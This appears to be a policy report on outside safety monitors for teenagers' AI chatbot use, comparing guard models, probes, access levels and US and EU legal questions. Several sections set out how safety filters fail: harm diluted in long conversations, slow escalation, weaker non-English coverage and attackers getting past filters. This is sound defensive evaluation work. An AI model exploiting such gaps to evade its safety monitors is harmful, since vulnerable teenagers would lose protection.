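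For one household, the number of false alarms may still be bearable. A teenager who has ten conversations a day with a chatbot would set off about three a month on average, though one who writes horror stories might set off dozens and most would set off none. The greater risk is that parents stop taking the alerts seriously and ignore a real one.

Reducing the false alarm rate helps most. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the tool in the example would send 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. A human reviewer could achieve the same result by removing nine in ten false alerts and keeping all the true ones, but someone would have to pay the reviewer, who would also read users' conversations. A tool could also make fewer mistakes by analyzing several weeks of conversations together, although short deletion deadlines would make that harder.

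A family could use a monitoring tool only when a child is already at risk, for example after a suicide attempt. Danger is much more common among these children, so an alert is much more likely to be correct. This is a good argument for targeted use, but not for monitoring every teenager by default.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. If a parent asks how the week has been going, 11 unnecessary conversations for each useful one may be acceptable. If the police come to the house, that ratio is clearly unacceptable. Scale also matters. Bluesky pointed out that users upload about half a million posts with images or video a day, so even a 1% error rate in detecting adult content would mean up to 5,000 mistakes daily.

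### Who uses the tools, and who pays for them

A tool that works protects only the families who use it, and most don't use any. In European surveys that Stoilova and colleagues cite, the share of parents of 9- to 16-year-olds who used parental controls ranged from 11% in Lithuania to about a third in Norway, Poland and Spain, with Germany at 24%. A separate international survey found that less than 3% of parents used them in each of the five countries where the question was asked, including Italy, the Philippines and South Africa. More parents are interested in the tools than use them. In most of the countries where parents were asked, at least half expected the tools to make them feel more in control, but between a third and two thirds didn't know how or whether they would work.

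Part of the explanation is the effort these tools require. Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, tried to switch on every safety tool on eight popular services. This took an average of 79 minutes per service, or more than ten hours in total, according to Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* Facebook and Instagram had 61 tools between them. Within a year, 29% of all the tools had changed, so a careful parent would soon have to check them again.

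These were the companies' own controls, and the result is one of the better practical arguments for allowing third-party tools. With permission to change settings, which Sammy's Law would grant, a single outside tool could do those ten hours of work for the parent and repeat it whenever a platform changed something.

Filters that are on by default reach far more people than optional tools do. When Nextdoor filtered comments automatically and offered a switch to show them all, people used the switch less than 1% of the times they saw it. Users may have liked the filter or never thought about it, but it covered nearly everyone. Outside tools can't reach as large a share of users unless a school or a parent chooses them for the user.

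Money is a bigger problem for some tools than for others. Most people who make Bluesky's feeds are unpaid hobbyists. One of the site's largest news feeds carries advertisements and earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, and its owner gave about half of that to related projects. The developer of a popular feed-building tool told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 sponsors had covered most of his server costs until a surge of new users around the American elections.

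Labellers have an even harder time, because they have to read unpleasant posts and argue with the people who wrote them. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reported in its June issue that the two biggest labellers devoted to content moderation had quit. IFTAS (2025), a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, closed its Bluesky labeller in March 2025, along with several other safety services that it could no longer sustain. Bluesky set aside only $10,000 to help labellers, in grants of $500, and its *Labeling Services Microgrants* programme has not accepted new applications since 2025.

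Bryan Newbold, who works on Bluesky's underlying technology, wrote in *AT Moderation Architecture* that he expected moderation services to be the hardest part of the system to sustain independently, in both human and financial terms. He thought the companies behind commercial apps should pay for them. Under a similar arrangement for chatbots, AI providers would fund the services that check their products, which would keep those services running but make them less independent.

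Zuckerman and Brickman found a similar divide across social media tools. Businesses pay large sums for software that analyses how their posts perform, while individuals expect to pay little or nothing. Reports+, one of the most popular products for individuals, has 339,000 ratings in Apple's app store and appeals mainly to people who want to know who has viewed their Instagram profile. There are online warnings that it collects users' passwords, so popularity is a poor guide to whether a tool is safe or useful.

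Child-safety tools are an exception to the shortage of money because parents and schools pay for them. Worldwide sales of parental-control software were already around $1.5 billion in 2017. A company like Bark or Gaggle has a much better chance of surviving than a volunteer labeller, and could probably afford to connect to a chatbot if the provider let it. But parents and schools have no good way to compare products, since they can count the false alarms but not the dangers the software missed. Without independent tests that measure both, vendors compete mainly on price, reassurance and stories of children saved.

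## How well do outside filters work on AI models, and what access do they need?

Parents can find few independent error rates for the monitoring products on sale, but researchers have tested many of the guard models that vendors could build into these products. The best of these models work well on short, clear-cut messages and need access only to the text. They do much worse on long conversations and in some languages, and more access would fix only part of that problem.

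### How a guard model decides

Suppose a companion app runs a guard model on the 15-year-old's conversations. The app passes each message from the teenager to the guard, along with a list of forbidden categories. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes how Llama Guard, a free guard model from Meta, generates its verdict as text. It labels the message safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the category. If the message passes, the app sends it to the chatbot. The guard then checks the reply, preferably with the teenager's message, because "Yes, that should be enough" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

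Before it writes its verdict, the guard assigns a probability to each possible next word. Software can turn two of those probabilities into a score:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

The app acts when the score passes a threshold. "I don't want to be here any more" could be about a dull party or about suicide, and might score 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, but would also flag more harmless complaints about parties. A lower threshold therefore means fewer misses but more false alarms, and if the tool holds messages back, each false alarm blocks a harmless message.

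With Qwen3Guard, an open-weight filter from Alibaba, catching more harmful text means wrongly flagging more harmless text. It has a middle label, "controversial", which the customer can treat as harmful (the strict setting) or harmless (the loose setting). *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested both settings on texts of about 250 words. The strict setting caught 88% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless ones, while the loose setting caught 57% and wrongly flagged 4%. A family might reasonably want the strict setting after a suicide attempt and the loose one at other times.

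Older guards have fixed categories, so changing the rules means retraining the model. Newer ones read a policy that the customer writes. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy serves as the model's standing instructions, the model reasons about the text, and its answer ends with VIOLATION or SAFE. A vendor could tell it to flag any mention of a plan or a method but ignore sad song lyrics, and change that rule the same day.

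*LPG* (2026) found that guards that reason in writing are more than ten times slower than those that don't. *AdaGuard* (2026) proposes a guard that gives a verdict on each policy in a list but writes out its reasoning only for the verdicts it predicts will be hard. Reasoning may not help at all. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier and a reasoning guard on the same data, and the classifier was as accurate with about a hundredth of the computation. Na suggests that existing tests may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference.

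Models can also struggle to apply written policies correctly. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of answers correct. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so a vendor that looks only for self-harm may be better off training its own.

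### What independent tests found

The most useful comparison comes from people who don't sell guard models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, some dedicated guards and others general models instructed to act as judges. The first test used 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, including self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. A second test used replies. The table shows some of the systems that caught the most.

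| System | What it checked | Harm caught | False alarms | Delay | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (guard) | Requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | Requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (guard) | Replies | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | Replies | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
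| Ministral 3B (general) | Replies | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |

The best guards and the best general models caught about the same share of harmful content, and the guards were typically about five times faster. Few teenagers would notice a delay of a fifth of a second. At these prices, checking 3,000 messages a month with Qwen3Guard would cost a vendor less than 40 cents, though the bill would rise if the guard reread the whole conversation for every check.

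Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline requests, which makes these false alarm rates look better than they otherwise would. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used seven public test sets that include insults without slurs and harmless questions that sound alarming. Among small general models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini did better, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones. The four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more harm of kinds their documentation didn't cover.

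Other tests found similar differences. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards. Some caught most harm but often flagged safe text, while others did the reverse. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers more than text, two of the top three systems were general models that had not been trained as guards. *Omni-UBench* also warns that a system can earn a high safety score by blocking indiscriminately, so a buyer needs to know both how often a filter misses harm and how often it flags safe content. Determined attackers can get past any of these filters, so the figures are a better guide to ordinary use than to deliberate attacks.

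The closest test for the parent's purpose is *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, by Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025). They wrote 900 simulated messages from people in crisis and 900 ordinary messages about health. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 42% of the crises and raised one false alarm. NVIDIA's filter caught 76% but raised 220 false alarms. A filter from Verily, a health technology company, caught 99% and raised seven.

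Most of the researchers work for Verily, which also built the test. The crises included neglect and psychosis, which the two general-purpose filters weren't designed to find. The gap narrowed on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA collection. OpenAI's service caught 88%, NVIDIA's guard 91% and Verily's filter 98%, but Verily's filter also flagged 14% of the harmless messages. A specialised filter seems to miss less, but Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a person would still need to sort its alerts.

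### Other languages

Developers train most guard models mainly on English text. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn questions from 155 African experts, such as doctors and teachers, into policies and conversations in English and ten African languages. They scored each system out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught. Llama Guard 3 scored 50 in English and 38 when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language. The same change lowered the score of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard from 97 to 78, the larger one from 95 to 52, and DeepSeek 3.1, a very large general model, from 98 to 81.

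Leaving the policy in English was an easy fix that brought the larger safeguard model back up to 81, but it made some other models worse. Part of the decline may also come from machine translation, which Abdullahi and colleagues used throughout and checked by hand only in samples.

Providers' own safeguards also vary by language, and they aren't always strongest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined how reliably 61 configurations of closed models refused harmful requests in ten languages. Of these, 22 were weaker in English than in languages with little training data. A family that speaks Yoruba at home therefore can't infer much from a filter's English score, whether the provider or a third party made the filter.

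### Long conversations

A teenager's chat can run to tens of thousands of words. Chen and colleagues hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text of different lengths. Across the 15 guards and settings they tested, the share of harmful passages caught fell by about 50 percentage points as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words. Qwen3Guard, which did very well on single messages, also caught a smaller share in longer text.

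| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Harm caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Short, clear-cut requests (Waibl and colleagues) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 250 words (Chen and colleagues) | 87.9% | 15.3% |
| 4,000 words (Chen and colleagues) | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| 32,000 words (Chen and colleagues) | 33.5% | 4.8% |

The main cause was dilution, as the guards gave less weight to the harmful passage when the harmless text grew. When Chen and colleagues instead filled the whole length with copies of the harmful passage, the share caught fell much less, from 85% to 68%. Vendors can reduce the problem by splitting a conversation into pieces and checking each one, which improved the average result of six guards by 22%.

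But splitting doesn't work when the harm lies in the direction of the conversation. A chatbot that slowly encourages a teenager to stop eating may never write an alarming sentence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a filter that keeps a running assessment of the session. On 750 human-written conversations that gradually became harmful, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.70 for Llama Guard 3, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filter's designers ran the test, so it may overstate the filter's advantage. The result is still plausible, because no filter can detect a trend from one message. A good monitor would probably use both methods.

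Long conversations also give a filter more chances to block something harmless. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. It would then interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations (1 − 0.99^50). In practice errors cluster, which lowers that share. If the filter blocked every message in some of these conversations and none in the rest, it would interrupt only 1% of them.

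A filter that blocks replies therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that sends a parent an occasional alert. Filters for narrow subjects can achieve such rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filter to stop help with weapons of mass destruction flagged 0.05% of real queries in a month-long trial. Even if all those flags were wrong, a filter with that rate would wrongly interrupt only about 2.5% of 50-message conversations.

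### Adding an outside filter to the provider's own

Nobody outside the companies can run a full comparison between outside filters and the ones providers use. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic doesn't offer them separately. OpenAI published one comparison, in which its internal tool scored 52.2% on the test with several policies, about six points more than the larger model it released. The two were nearly equal on two older public test sets. So the provider may keep a somewhat better filter for itself, at least for its own rules.

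A second check could catch failures that a chatbot's training doesn't prevent. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 18 chatbots. Unless the developer had added instructions about talking to teenagers, more than 80% of the chatbots failed more often on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when the teenager pushed back on an answer. Failure rates rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. The study used developer APIs, so it didn't test any extra filters in the consumer apps.

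How much a second filter adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a provider's filter misses 10% of 1,000 harmful messages, it lets 100 through. An outside filter that misses 20% of harmful messages would miss 20 of those 100 if the two filters' errors were independent, so 2% of the original messages would get past both. If the errors overlapped fully, the outside filter would miss all 100 and add no protection. The real figure will usually lie between 2% and 10%, but it can't be calculated from the outside filter's overall miss rate. To find it, a vendor would have to test its tool on the messages the provider's filter missed.

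False blocks mostly add up. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, independently, together block almost 2%.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A separate classifier looked for suicide and self-harm, and the chatbot was also trained to respond to them. Among the sessions that an AI judge picked out as possible cases, the classifier had flagged 456. Clinicians confirmed another 80 that it had missed, so it missed at least 15% of the genuine cases in that group. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources, so the two layers didn't often fail together. However, four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and the audit could have overlooked cases that both the classifier and the judge missed.

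### Perspective API

Overlap is likely when everyone uses the same filter, and for years many used Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scored text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning roughly how likely a comment was to drive people out of a discussion. Newspapers used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw also listed an experimental browser extension that let readers set how much toxicity they saw, an early piece of middleware. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and found 241 papers that used or studied it.

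Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues object that using the same tool to filter training data and evaluate the finished model can't reveal the tool's mistakes. Perspective made many mistakes. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, and it processed only the first 501 characters of any text.

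Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When researchers later rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. A parent's monitor that depended on such a service could suddenly become less sensitive, and neither the vendor nor the family would know why the alerts had stopped.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service. Jigsaw cites weaker demand for a standalone tool as one reason, which is fair, since general models can now do the same job and more. But it offers users no direct help with moving to another tool. The obvious free replacement is OpenAI's moderation service. Hartmann and colleagues criticise it for the same weakness, which is that the model can change while its name stays the same. An open-weight guard avoids this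 because a vendor can keep the version it tested. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, even the larger safeguard model runs on a single data-centre chip, so small vendors could afford to run it.

### What model internals would add

The filters described so far work from text. A provider can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations as it processes a message. Because the chatbot has already computed these activations, running the probe takes almost no extra compute.

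Google DeepMind's results show why that appeals to providers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. On a combined error measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the chosen probe scored 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as those models. When it passed its 8% least certain cases to Flash, the error fell below what either achieved alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. They also have trouble with slow escalation, and the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash.

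Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a second advantage. They compared a probe inside Claude with separate classifiers that read the text, using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract information about weapons. The probe did almost as well as the better text classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe and a text classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two text classifiers were, which makes the probe useful as a second filter. The finished system used about a fortieth as much compute as running one text classifier on everything.

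Outside these two companies, the results are less favourable. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared a probe with Llama Guard at similar false alarm rates. The probe was better at catching disguised requests, but it caught only 65% of openly harmful ones, while Llama Guard caught 97%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When the researchers moved the same probes to related models, the range rose to 38% to 68%, so a vendor might have to rebuild its probe whenever the provider updated the chatbot. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Activations show fairly well whether a subject is risky, but much less reliably whether the person has a legitimate reason to discuss it. A probe could therefore wrongly flag a teenager who is writing an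 essay about suicide prevention.

None of these studies tested probes on young people in distress, so it is unknown what probes would add for the parent. A vendor could also get some of the benefit of probes without the provider's help. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* read the activations of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, as the model processed the text. A vendor that receives the conversation could run it through an open-weight model in the same way, but it would have to pay to run that model and would not see ChatGPT's own activations.

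### Why providers keep internals closed

Providers object first that access would help rivals copy their models. A rival can make its own model imitate another by training it on that model's answers. Word probabilities make this easier because they show how likely the model was to choose other words, and hidden reasoning helps by showing the steps that led to the answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. Earlier that year, researchers had used information from OpenAI's API to recover one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI then restricted the API.

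The other objection is that a model's reasoning could leak secrets. It may repeat a deployer's confidential instructions, or a detail from an uploaded file that the model withheld from its answer. It can also be false. OpenAI warns that its safeguard models' reasoning may include invented content and may not reflect the policy they were given. A parent who read speculation in a chatbot's reasoning that their child might be suicidal could easily mistake it for a finding.

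Both objections are strong reasons not to give activations or raw reasoning to every registered vendor, but weak reasons to withhold the conversation, which the user can already read and copy. A vendor serving 100,000 families would hold a large collection of a chatbot's answers, but a rival can already buy answers in bulk through the developer API, and a ban on secondary use would bar the vendor from using its collection for other purposes.

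As a compromise between sharing only the text and sharing the model's internals, the provider could run a probe itself and send the vendor only the score. A single number for each message gives a rival almost nothing to copy and can't contain a secret. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small text model, so the computing required is a poor reason to refuse. Providers don't always share even scores, though. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial filters gave a verdict without any measure of confidence.

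### Which access is worth asking for

| Access | What the tool gains | What the provider exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The teenager's messages only | Can catch a direct statement of risk | Nothing new |
| Both sides of the conversation, as it happens | Can catch harmful replies and slow changes | Nothing the user can't see |
| Notice of model changes | Can retest before alerts become unreliable | Release dates |
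| The provider's own risk score | A second opinion, perhaps with different errors | A little about how its filter works |
| Word probabilities | Unclear for this purpose | Material that helps rivals copy the model |
| Hidden reasoning | Possibly an earlier warning | The same, plus possible secrets |
| Activations | Very cheap checks, possibly with different errors | The most about the model's design |

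The second row offers the biggest gain for the least exposure. In Anthropic's tests, people trying to defeat the filters found about half as many serious gaps per attempt when a classifier read each reply together with the conversation, instead of checking messages and replies separately. The counts were small, 13 gaps in one system and two in the other, but the direction is as expected, since half a conversation is harder to judge than the whole. A provider can give a filter both sides of the conversation, while a keyboard that records only the teenager's typing can't.

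Providers can give notice of model changes with almost no effort, and Perspective's history is reason enough to require it. The risk score is also worth requesting, as long as the vendor treats it as one input, because a vendor that only repeated OpenAI's score would make all the same errors.

For now, providers should keep word probabilities, reasoning and activations to themselves. Justifying wider access would require a kind of test that nobody has published. A vendor's probe would run on the provider's own servers, and clinicians would count how many conversations about self-harm it catches that a good text filter misses.

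## Would a mandate be lawful, and who answers when a tool fails?

A live copy of both sides of the conversation would help a monitor most, and it is probably also the easiest kind of access for an American law to require. The constitutional risk is higher if the law also lets outside software block the chatbot's replies, and much higher still if it lets the software rewrite them.

### The provider's own speech

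The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Keller argues that it rules out many of the more ambitious plans for regulating platforms. Congress can't make Facebook take down lawful medical misinformation, as some on the left would like, or carry particular messages, as some on the right would. She calls middleware "a path forward in a neighborhood full of dead ends" because she thinks it violates neither of these limits, presumably because each user, not the government, decides what to filter.

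Lawyers who fight online safety laws in court are less sure that a mandate would be lawful. Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*, reviewed 19 bills, including Sammy's Law, and warned that forcing online services to integrate their features with competitors' services "may also be unconstitutional". Their firm brought many of the suits that defeated earlier laws and could gain work from challenges to new ones, but the argument is serious. OpenAI decides how ChatGPT talks about suicide, sex or politics, and a law that lets another company alter the answer takes away part of that decision. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked, for much the same reason.

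The Court's main recent ruling on the subject is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that restricted platforms' power to remove posts. The justices sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts hadn't worked out everything the laws covered. But the majority said that selecting and ordering posts for something like Facebook's News Feed is expression, and that a state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of views. It also said that a duty to carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only when it alters or disrupts the company's own expression.

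*Moody* was about feeds of posts that people had written, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are anybody's speech. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI model. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

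In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, left in force most of a California law on personalised social media feeds for minors. It reasoned that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts. An AI provider would have a decent case that its model's replies are expressive, since it writes rules for how the model should answer and trains the model to follow them. Drafters would be wise to assume that the replies get some protection as speech, and to consider how each duty would affect them.

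A duty to share data wouldn't change what the chatbot says. ChatGPT would answer the 15-year-old as it otherwise would, and a copy would go to the monitor. In 2006 the Supreme Court let Congress press law schools to admit military recruiters, partly because hosting the recruiters didn't change what the schools said, and sending a copy seems to interfere even less. A requirement to share the provider's own risk score would be harder to defend, because the score is an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A private score about one teenager is much less political, but it would be safer to keep sharing it voluntary.

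American law has long let people block speech they don't want to receive. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company stop sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. In 2000 it struck down limits on sexual cable channels because requiring cable operators to block a channel for any household that asked would have been less restrictive. A right to use a tool that blocks some of a chatbot's replies looks similar, at least for adults. Teenagers have free speech rights too, and in 2011 the Court doubted that a state could stop children from hearing things unless their parents had agreed. A mandate to allow safety tools would differ from such a law because nothing would be blocked until a parent chose to use a tool, and the First Amendment restrains governments, not parents.

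If a vendor rewrote a reply and ChatGPT displayed the result, OpenAI could argue that the law forced it to deliver words it never chose. A label naming the vendor would help users, but a court might still strike down the law, because the majority in *Moody* said that a platform's First Amendment protection doesn't depend on whether anyone mistakes a post's views for the platform's. The provider would have a much weaker complaint if the reply left its servers unaltered and the user's own software changed it on the phone. Safety tools seldom need to rewrite replies, so a mandate could leave out the right to do so.

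A law that burdens speech can still survive a court challenge. If it doesn't single out particular ideas, courts usually ask whether it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Protecting children is clearly important enough. Proof would be the weaker point, because nobody has shown in a well-designed trial that monitoring tools prevent serious harm. In the 2011 case, the Court gave little weight to studies that found only a correlation between violent games and aggression.

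### Tools built without permission

Families already use monitoring software that no AI provider has approved, and a mandate would matter less if the software's makers were safe from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, best known for protecting platforms from suits over their users' posts, also gives these makers some protection. Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects providers and users of online services from liability for giving others the technical means to restrict access to material the provider or user considers objectionable. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit used this provision to protect Kaspersky, an antivirus company, from a suit by a company whose software it had blocked. In 2019 the same court ruled that the provision doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons.

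Ethan Zuckerman sued Meta in May 2024 to find out whether the provision also protects a tool that the platform dislikes. Facebook had threatened the maker of the original Unfollow Everything, and Zuckerman wanted a ruling before he released his own version. In November 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case as premature because the tool didn't exist yet, leaving the question undecided. Zuckerman and Brickman wrote in December 2025 that the court had invited them to resume the case once they had working code, and that Meta had made such code hard to write.

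Even if Zuckerman won, the provision would protect toolmakers from lawsuits without giving their tools any access. He and Brickman accept that Meta could still refuse an API or obscure its code. The provision also fits the parent's case badly, because an alert about self-harm doesn't restrict access to anything, as a filter that hides a reply does. Zuckerman and Brickman now also rely on subsection (b), in which Congress declared a policy of encouraging technologies that give families control over what they receive. That would cover more kinds of tool, but a declaration of policy doesn't normally give anyone a right to sue or a defence.

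The greater danger for toolmakers has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media feeds in one place, lost to Facebook under this law in 2016. Its users had willingly given it their passwords, but it kept accessing Facebook after the company told it in writing to stop.

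A dispute over an AI shopping assistant has since narrowed the law's reach. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging in its complaint that the assistant was "covertly posing as a human customer" (quoted in Chaffer, *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*). In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of the store while the case continued.

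On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

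The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and they left claims under other laws open. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case was then still in the trial court, with no final decision. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

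Whether hacking law applies to software that monitors chatbot conversations now depends heavily on the software's design. A browser extension that reads the ChatGPT page on the family's computer and sends the text to its maker works much like Comet, so hacking law probably doesn't apply to it, at least in the western states. A vendor whose own servers log in with the teenager's password looks more like Power Ventures. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) likewise advises technology companies that designs are safer when the user's device stays the point of contact.

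Both designs still face risks under contract law. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service, and OpenAI's terms already forbid automated extraction. hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an important appeal under the anti-hacking law but later lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. The family is also at legal risk. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog on which McCarthy wrote, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead. OpenAI is unlikely to sue a worried parent, but it could close the account.

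Chaffer distinguishes the user's delegation, which determines whom the software acts for, from the platform's permission, which determines where it may act. Families can already delegate to a safety tool. A mandate would supply the platform's permission by law, and it should state plainly that using a registered tool on the official interface violates neither the anti-hacking law nor the provider's terms.

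### Delegated access in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation already lets people move data they have provided to a company, and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. This right covers a teenager's messages more clearly than the chatbot's replies, and it doesn't include a live feed, which the Digital Markets Act requires only of designated gatekeepers. Conversations about self-harm are health data, so a monitor would normally need explicit consent, but it is less clear whether the teenager or a parent must give it. The age at which children can consent to online services themselves is 15 in France and 16 in Germany, so a 15-year-old's consent might be enough in France but not in Germany. Once the vendor has the data, it is responsible for its own handling of that data.

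An EU product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product causes someone a medically recognised psychological injury, they can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it, which would include a monitor. If a defective chatbot and somebody else's mistake both contributed to the harm, the provider can't pay the victim less because of that mistake, though it may try to recover part of the money afterwards.

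### Missed dangers and blocked help

Suppose the parent connects a monitor, the teenager spends a week describing a plan for suicide, and no alert comes. American law has no special rule for this, so a court would start with ordinary negligence and product liability.

The AI provider is still responsible for its own chatbot. Judge Conway let Garcia's product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's app go ahead, and her reasoning would still apply if a family had also installed a monitor. Providers that call their chatbots' replies protected speech may also weaken their defence under Section 230. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to rule that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect TikTok from a suit over a ten-year-old's death. A chatbot's replies look even more like the company's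 own expression than TikTok's recommendations do.

The toolmaker's liability depends heavily on what it promised. A company that takes on the job of protecting someone can be liable if it is careless and people relied on it. But even good guard models miss some dangerous messages, so one miss doesn't prove carelessness, and the family would also have to show that an alert would have changed what happened. Their case would be much easier if the toolmaker had advertised that it would catch every warning sign. If a filter wrongly blocks a reply that contained a crisis line, the toolmaker could try to use Section 230(c)(2)(B) as a defense, which suits claims about overblocking far better than claims about missed messages.

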